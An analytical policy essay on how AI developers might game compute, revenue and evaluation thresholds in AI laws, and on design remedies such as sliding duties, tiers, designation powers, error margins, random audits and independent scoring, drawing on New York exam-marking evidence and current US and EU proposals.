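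The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common gaming is, which nobody knows for AI. If developers gamed 1% of cases, only 7% of flags would be correct, and if they gamed 20%, 67% would be.

A second test can help a great deal. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, 77% of the cases that both tests flag will be gamed. But the two tests' mistakes often have a common cause. A developer with excellent algorithms may have both an unusually capable model and a total that fell after the law took effect. If the second test flags half of the honest cases that the first one flagged, only 40% of the cases that both flag will be gamed. Checks based on different records, such as a repeated evaluation and a cloud provider's bills, are less likely to make the same mistakes.

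A flag should therefore lead to questions before a penalty. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about verifying agreements on AI, recommends studying typical false alarms and their causes beforehand. The parties should also agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. For a compute total, the first request might be for the run's dated plan and the reason for any change to it, and the next for the logs. Most honest developers could settle the matter at the first step.

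There are so few large models that this would not take many investigators. A regulator that checked 40 models with the test above would expect to flag five or six, one or two of them correctly, and could investigate every flagged model.

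## Designing thresholds that are harder to game

Investigating suspicious models catches gaming only after a rule has created an incentive for it. Lawmakers can weaken that incentive by changing where duties begin, what counts towards the threshold and who measures it. Each change has drawbacks, and several create new ways to evade the rule.

### Slopes and tiers

In the compliance-cost model used earlier, a $2 million burden at the threshold held back training runs planned up to 23% above it. Most of that response comes from the sudden jump in cost. Suppose the burden instead rose steadily from zero at the threshold to $2 million at twice the threshold. In the earlier example 10^26 operations cost $81.3 million, so the charge would add about 2.5% to the price of each operation above the line. A developer would stop exactly at the threshold only if its planned run, as a multiple of the threshold,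 was below

1 + F/(k·T) = 1 + 2/81.3 ≈ 1.025

where F is the charge at twice the threshold, k is the price of an operation and T is the threshold. The range of runs that end at the line falls from 23% to 2.5%. Larger runs would shrink too, but only by about 2.4%. A developer that wanted 1.23 × 10^26 operations would use 1.20 × 10^26 and pay $0.4 million. Pakistan's tax reform supports the prediction, since the bunching at its notches disappeared once kinks had replaced them.

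A slope would also leave fewer developers with a strong reason to report falsely, though it would give more of them a weak one. With a notch, a developer that really used 1.04 × 10^26 operations could save $2 million by hiding about 4% of them. With the slope, it would save only $80,000. But a developer at 1.9 × 10^26, which could hardly have claimed to be below the notch, would now save $380,000 by hiding a tenth of its total.

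The calculation treats compliance as a sum of money, but only some duties can increase as smoothly as a payment. A regulator could scale its fees, the number of tests it requires or the size of the sample an auditor checks. New York will charge large developers a share of its regulator's costs, and that share could depend on their size. But a developer either reports an accident or doesn't, and a partial risk framework is of little use. Where such a duty costs developers little, lawmakers can avoid the notch by applying it to everyone.

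Tiers are a compromise. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill in the US House of Representatives, has two tiers for developers of models above 10^26 operations. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would have to publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also face assessments by a government-licensed organisation.

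Tiers don't necessarily reduce bunching. If lawmakers split the $2 million into four steps of $500,000 at well-separated thresholds, developers would shrink runs planned up to 11% above each threshold. Those four ranges add up to 44%, more than the 23% at a single notch. The advantage of tiers is that no developer would cut its run by more than about 10%, compared with up to 19% with a single notch.

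### Several criteria and the power to designate

Adding a second threshold can make a rule easier or harder to avoid, depending on whether the two are joined by "and" or "or". Suppose compliance would cost a developer $2 million, trimming a training run to stay below one threshold would cost $0.4 million, and holding revenue below the other would cost $3 million. If the rule covers only developers above both thresholds, the developer trims the run and avoids the rule. If the rule covers developers above either threshold, avoiding it would take both steps and cost $3.4 million, so the developer complies.

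California and the FRONTIER Act both require a developer to meet every criterion to count as "large". The bill's $50 million revenue requirement is low enough that a company spending $1 billion on AI will usually meet it, but a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell could train the world's largest model without qualifying.

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists six measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion of capital raised for AI and more than 500 AI staff. If meeting any one were enough for the rule to apply, a company would struggle to stay below all six, but the rule could also cover companies that qualify only because they are popular with investors.

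The EU supplements its compute threshold by letting the Commission designate models below it, under Article 51 of the AI Act. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current American state law.

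The chance of designation makes stopping just below the line less valuable. If the Commission designated half of the models that stopped there, avoiding a $2 million burden would be worth $1 million on average. The range of runs held back would fall only from 23% to about 16%, because it shrinks much more slowly than that value. The Commission would have to designate more than 98% of those models to reduce the range to the slope's 2.5%.

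Designation is better suited to cases where the compute count leaves out a lot. A student model distilled from a huge teacher may have a small compute total, but its benchmark results are visible. However, a developer can't be sure before training whether the duties will apply, and a company that feels singled out may go to court.

### Counting what belongs together

California tests a developer's revenue for the preceding calendar year. A company on track for $505 million in revenue could delay $6 million of December's sales until January and remain exempt for all of the next year. The FRONTIER Act would instead add up revenue from the previous 36 months and repeat the test on the first day of each month, so the same delay would keep the company exempt for one more month.

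The bill also removes some accounting choices. It counts development spending in full, whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years. Like California's law, it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's compute total and combines the finances of affiliated companies. But its definition of an affiliate refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that could exclude a subsidiary the developer owns directly, though a court might well reject that reading.

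The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a regulated model if the fine-tuning passed a separate compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The bill measured that cost at the average market price of cloud computing, so a developer with its own chips couldn't have avoided coverage by charging itself a low internal price.

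No list of items will anticipate every arrangement, so lawmakers can add a general anti-avoidance clause. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms, forbids companies from splitting up their services to get below its size thresholds. An AI law could similarly treat two training stages or two companies as one if they were separated mainly to stay below a compute threshold.

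It is hard to prove that a developer split work to stay under the threshold, because developers also split work for ordinary reasons. An investigator would need dated plans or messages that mention the threshold. The clause should also exempt real reductions. Otherwise, a developer that trained a smaller model because of the law, and did nothing to make up for the lost capability, would still have the duties of a developer with a larger one.

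### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that frontier AI rules should apply to large developers instead of individual models. Once a company is covered, it has nothing to gain from keeping its next model just below a compute threshold. Company rules can also cover matters that aren't specific to one model, such as security. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a later Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape California's approach for years.

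A threshold based on AI research spending works best when the companies that lawmakers want to cover are far above it. If the threshold is $1 billion a year, a company that spends $20 billion can't plausibly get below it. A company that spends $1.05 billion has the same options as Chinese firms near their research targets, except that it would relabel research as other spending, rather than the reverse. It might book some experiments as customer service, or pay an independent contractor to run them.

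The definition of spending can create a worse problem by rewarding cuts to safety work. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its thresholds, so a developer just below $1 billion could stay exempt by cutting its safety tests. Excluding those categories would give developers a reason to relabel other spending as security or evaluation. Lawmakers could limit both problems by counting safety spending only up to a fixed share of the total.

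The main objection is that a company's size is a poor measure of danger. SB 53 itself contains a finding that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be needed (AGORA's text of the law). *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 Transformer article, adds that spending and user numbers track a model's performance less well than training compute does, and that regulators can get some of these figures only after release. The previous year's research budget is known before release, but a threshold based on it can miss a small team that distils a powerful model cheaply.

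### Margins for measurement error

An imprecise estimate can currently help a developer. Under the EU's 30% tolerance, a reported 9.24 × 10^24 operations is below the 10^25 threshold even if the real figure could be 1.2 × 10^25. A stricter rule would compare the upper end of the developer's margin of error with the threshold. The estimate would then have to be below 7.7 × 10^24 with a 30% margin, but could be as high as 9.5 × 10^24 with a 5% margin, so developers near the threshold would benefit from keeping better records.

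The same approach works for evaluations. If a capability trigger is a score of 50%, a test of 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points. To be 95% confident that a model is below the trigger, the regulator should require a score under

50 − 1.645 × 3.5 ≈ 44.2

or 44.2%. With 800 questions the limit rises to 47.1%, which rewards a developer for running a longer test. The rule also has to require the result of every run, so that the developer can't submit only the lowest.

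Lowering a threshold to add a margin guards against error, but developers that can control their totals will keep them just below the new limit. The regulator will also cover some harmless models that the old limit left out.

### Secret and random cutoffs

Developers can't stop just short of a threshold if they don't know where it is. Suppose a regulator secretly picked a threshold uniformly at random between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations. A developer that used 1.3 × 10^26 would have a 30% chance of being above it, so a $2 million burden would cost $0.6 million on average. Across that range, the expected cost rises steadily from zero to $2 million, as it did with the slope. A developer that cared only about the expected cost would respond in the same way, and bunching at 10^26 would nearly disappear.

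A secret cutoff raises serious legal objections. A company can't prepare a risk framework on time if it doesn't know that it needs one, and it would be unfair to fine a company for breaking a duty it couldn't have discovered. One of California's criteria is that developers should be able to tell their status before training. The cutoff also wouldn't stay secret, because each decision about a model would narrow the range of possible values.

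Regulators can get some of the benefit by keeping the threshold public and making the checks unpredictable. They can use test questions the developer has never seen, or fully audit training runs chosen at random. These checks deter manipulation only if the penalty is large enough. If a false total saves $2 million and auditors examine a quarter of runs, the penalty has to exceed $8 million even if every audit of a false total finds the error. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough unless one false total led to several violations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes penalties that depend on a company's global revenue and grow with repeated violations.

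### Revising the threshold

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops covering the abilities lawmakers had in mind. If algorithms kept improving at the pace Nesov guesses for 2026, equivalent to tripling compute each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) raises the same concern about new model designs that train more efficiently. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, recommends thresholds that change over time and clearer rules for counting.

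Lawmakers disagree about who should update thresholds and in which direction. The FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years but allows the Commerce Department only to raise the thresholds, not lower them. The department would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower them. Raising the thresholds keeps the number of regulated models manageable as computing gets cheaper, but it would leave out more of the efficient models that already fall below 10^26. California reviews its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. According to the California State Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

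Companies adapt to revisions, as Nvidia did when it designed new chips for each version of the export rules. Advance notice makes this easier. The federal bill would delay any increase for at least 180 days, so a developer that planned a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could wait for a higher threshold to take effect. Adjusting thresholds automatically by a published formula would remove the lobbying over each change, but developers could still wait for increases. SB 1047 would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year, which would have kept their real value steady but not accounted for better algorithms.

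### Taking the scoring away from interested parties

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from schools. New York's Regents Examinations are exit exams scored from 0 to 100. For much of the 2000s, students needed at least 55 in five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one. During that time, teachers marked the exams of students at their own school.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) used records of about 1.1 million New York City students and found sharp jumps in the distribution of scores at the pass marks. It estimated that between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all the tests. Students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English and 14 times as likely in history, according to Andrews (2016).

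The marking rules made manipulation easy, because schools had to re-mark any mathematics or science paper that scored between 60 and 64. Even honest re-marking would have favoured students, since it could raise a paper from 64 to 65, while papers already at 65 were not marked again.

| Year | Who marked the papers | Re-marking just below the pass mark | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2010 | Teachers at the student's school | Required in mathematics and science | Over 40% of scores just below |
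| 2011 | Teachers at the student's school | Forbidden | About 80% lower |
| 2012 | Teachers from other schools, at central sites | Forbidden | None detected |

The timing strongly suggests that the marking was responsible. Students couldn't have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the charts that converted marks into final scores. Two graders already rated each essay independently, but both could come from the same school, and this didn't prevent manipulation.

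Neither performance pay nor school ratings explained the pattern, and Dee and colleagues concluded that many teachers were trying to help students. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but cut the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10. An AI company's evaluators might likewise favour a colleague's model in a borderline case without being told to, so banning bonuses for good results wouldn't prevent all manipulation.

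For capability triggers, the 2011 reform suggests a rule that is easy to adopt. A developer should fix the number of evaluation runs beforehand, or repeat welcome and unwelcome results equally, rather than repeat an evaluation only when the result is unwelcome. Outside scoring protects better against gaming but is harder to arrange, since evaluators need secure access to models without their safeguards.

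Outsiders also lose some independence if the developer chooses and pays them. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund could pay them. The FRONTIER Act relies more on licences. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives the assessor a reason to be strict, possibly too strict, because it risks little by finding fault with a safe model.

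### The dispute over whom to cover

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, regardless of size, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom also wants Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

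If every company had the same duties, none could escape them by training a slightly smaller model. Disputes would instead be about definitions. A company might argue that it uses AI but isn't an AI company, or have an employee approve each step of automated research so that its models never work "without human input". Full independent testing would also be expensive for small firms, so legislators may well restrict the heavier duties to large ones. That would bring back a notch, bigger than the original. In the earlier model, a burden worth 10% of the training budget leads companies to scale back runs planned at up to 62% above the threshold.

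A bill that followed in December selects laboratories by rank instead of by a fixed size. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and limits the share of their computing power that goes to recursive self-improvement, with the caps adjusted every quarter. A laboratory can leave the top five only if another overtakes it, which makes it difficult to stop just short of the threshold. But a laboratory could still raise its limit by adding computing power for other uses. If the cap were 20%, a laboratory with 100 units could use 20 for self-improvement, and adding 50 units to serve customers would raise that to 30.

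Anthropic proposes lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, but only for companies that also have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the rule would burden smaller developers, while rich laboratories could easily absorb the cost.

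That would be a strong objection to a rule based on compute alone. A fixed cost of $5 million is 1% of $500 million in revenue, but 0.01% of $50 billion. But Anthropic's financial criteria exempt most of the companies that Sacks is worried about. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicts that the proposal will cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta. The comparison with the largest models also omits the many capable models that took less than 10^26 operations to train, including most of the Claude models released in 2026.

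Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 operations would make it much harder for large developers to game. A developer that wanted to use 6 × 10^25 operations would have to cut its training run by 83%. In the earlier model, it would lose net value equal to about 96% of its training budget, so no developer would do this to avoid a burden of 2%. Coverage would then depend on company size, and disputes would be about companies' finances. For example, a firm that sells AI as part of a larger software package could assign most of the price to the rest of the package and report little AI revenue. To avoid coverage, it would also have to stay under the research threshold, because meeting either of Anthropic's two financial criteria is enough.

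Transformer defends compute as a first filter. Regulators would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities but restrict only those that did badly. Transformer argues that testing every new model would waste money and could ruin start-ups. Cohere countered that small models increasingly beat large ones, citing Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. Training compute differed only about fivefold, because Meta trained its model on far more text. The example therefore weakens the case for compute less than it seems to, though a filter at 10^25 FLOP would have caught neither model.

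A first filter creates only a small notch for a developer that expects to pass. If testing costs 0.5% of the training budget, that developer would cut a run back to the line if it had planned to go up to 11% above it. Another developer might think its model has a 30% chance of failing, which would cost a further 10% of the budget in delays and safeguards. Its expected cost is 3.5% of the budget, and it would stop at the line even if it had planned a run 32% larger. Developers with the most worrying models would have the most reason to avoid the test, so regulators would need the power to test some models below the line.

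| Design choice | California's recommendations | Anthropic's proposal | FRONTIER Act | Compute as a first filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual duties | Baseline for all companies | One step, with penalties that rise with revenue | Two tiers of large developer | Testing first, restrictions only after bad results |
| Several criteria | No size criterion for the baseline | Compute, and either revenue or research spending | Compute, revenue and spending, all required | Could add cost or similar ability |
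| Cumulative counting | Left to legislation | Operations to count not defined | Later training, affiliates and 36 months of finances | Could add reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use |
| Company or model | Company | Mostly company | Mostly company | Model |
| Margin for error | Left to legislation | None | None in the definitions | None |
| Random or secret element | Left to legislation | Random choice of evaluators in some cases | Published cutoffs | None |
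| Revision | Left to legislation | At least yearly; perhaps a capability line later | At least every two years, upwards only | Line rises over time |
| Separate scorer | Independent testing at every stage | Outside evaluator as well as the company's own tests | Outside auditors, then licensed assessors | Not specified |

The proposals are strongest on outside evaluation, which has the best evidence behind it but which legislators have often resisted. CSIS notes that earlier versions of both the California and New York laws required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. Measurement has had less attention. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a separate OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on threshold definitions, measurement methods or assessors. Anthropic's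 scope provisions have a similar gap. They set a limit of 10^25 operations but don't specify whether synthetic data, discarded runs or a teacher model's training count towards it.
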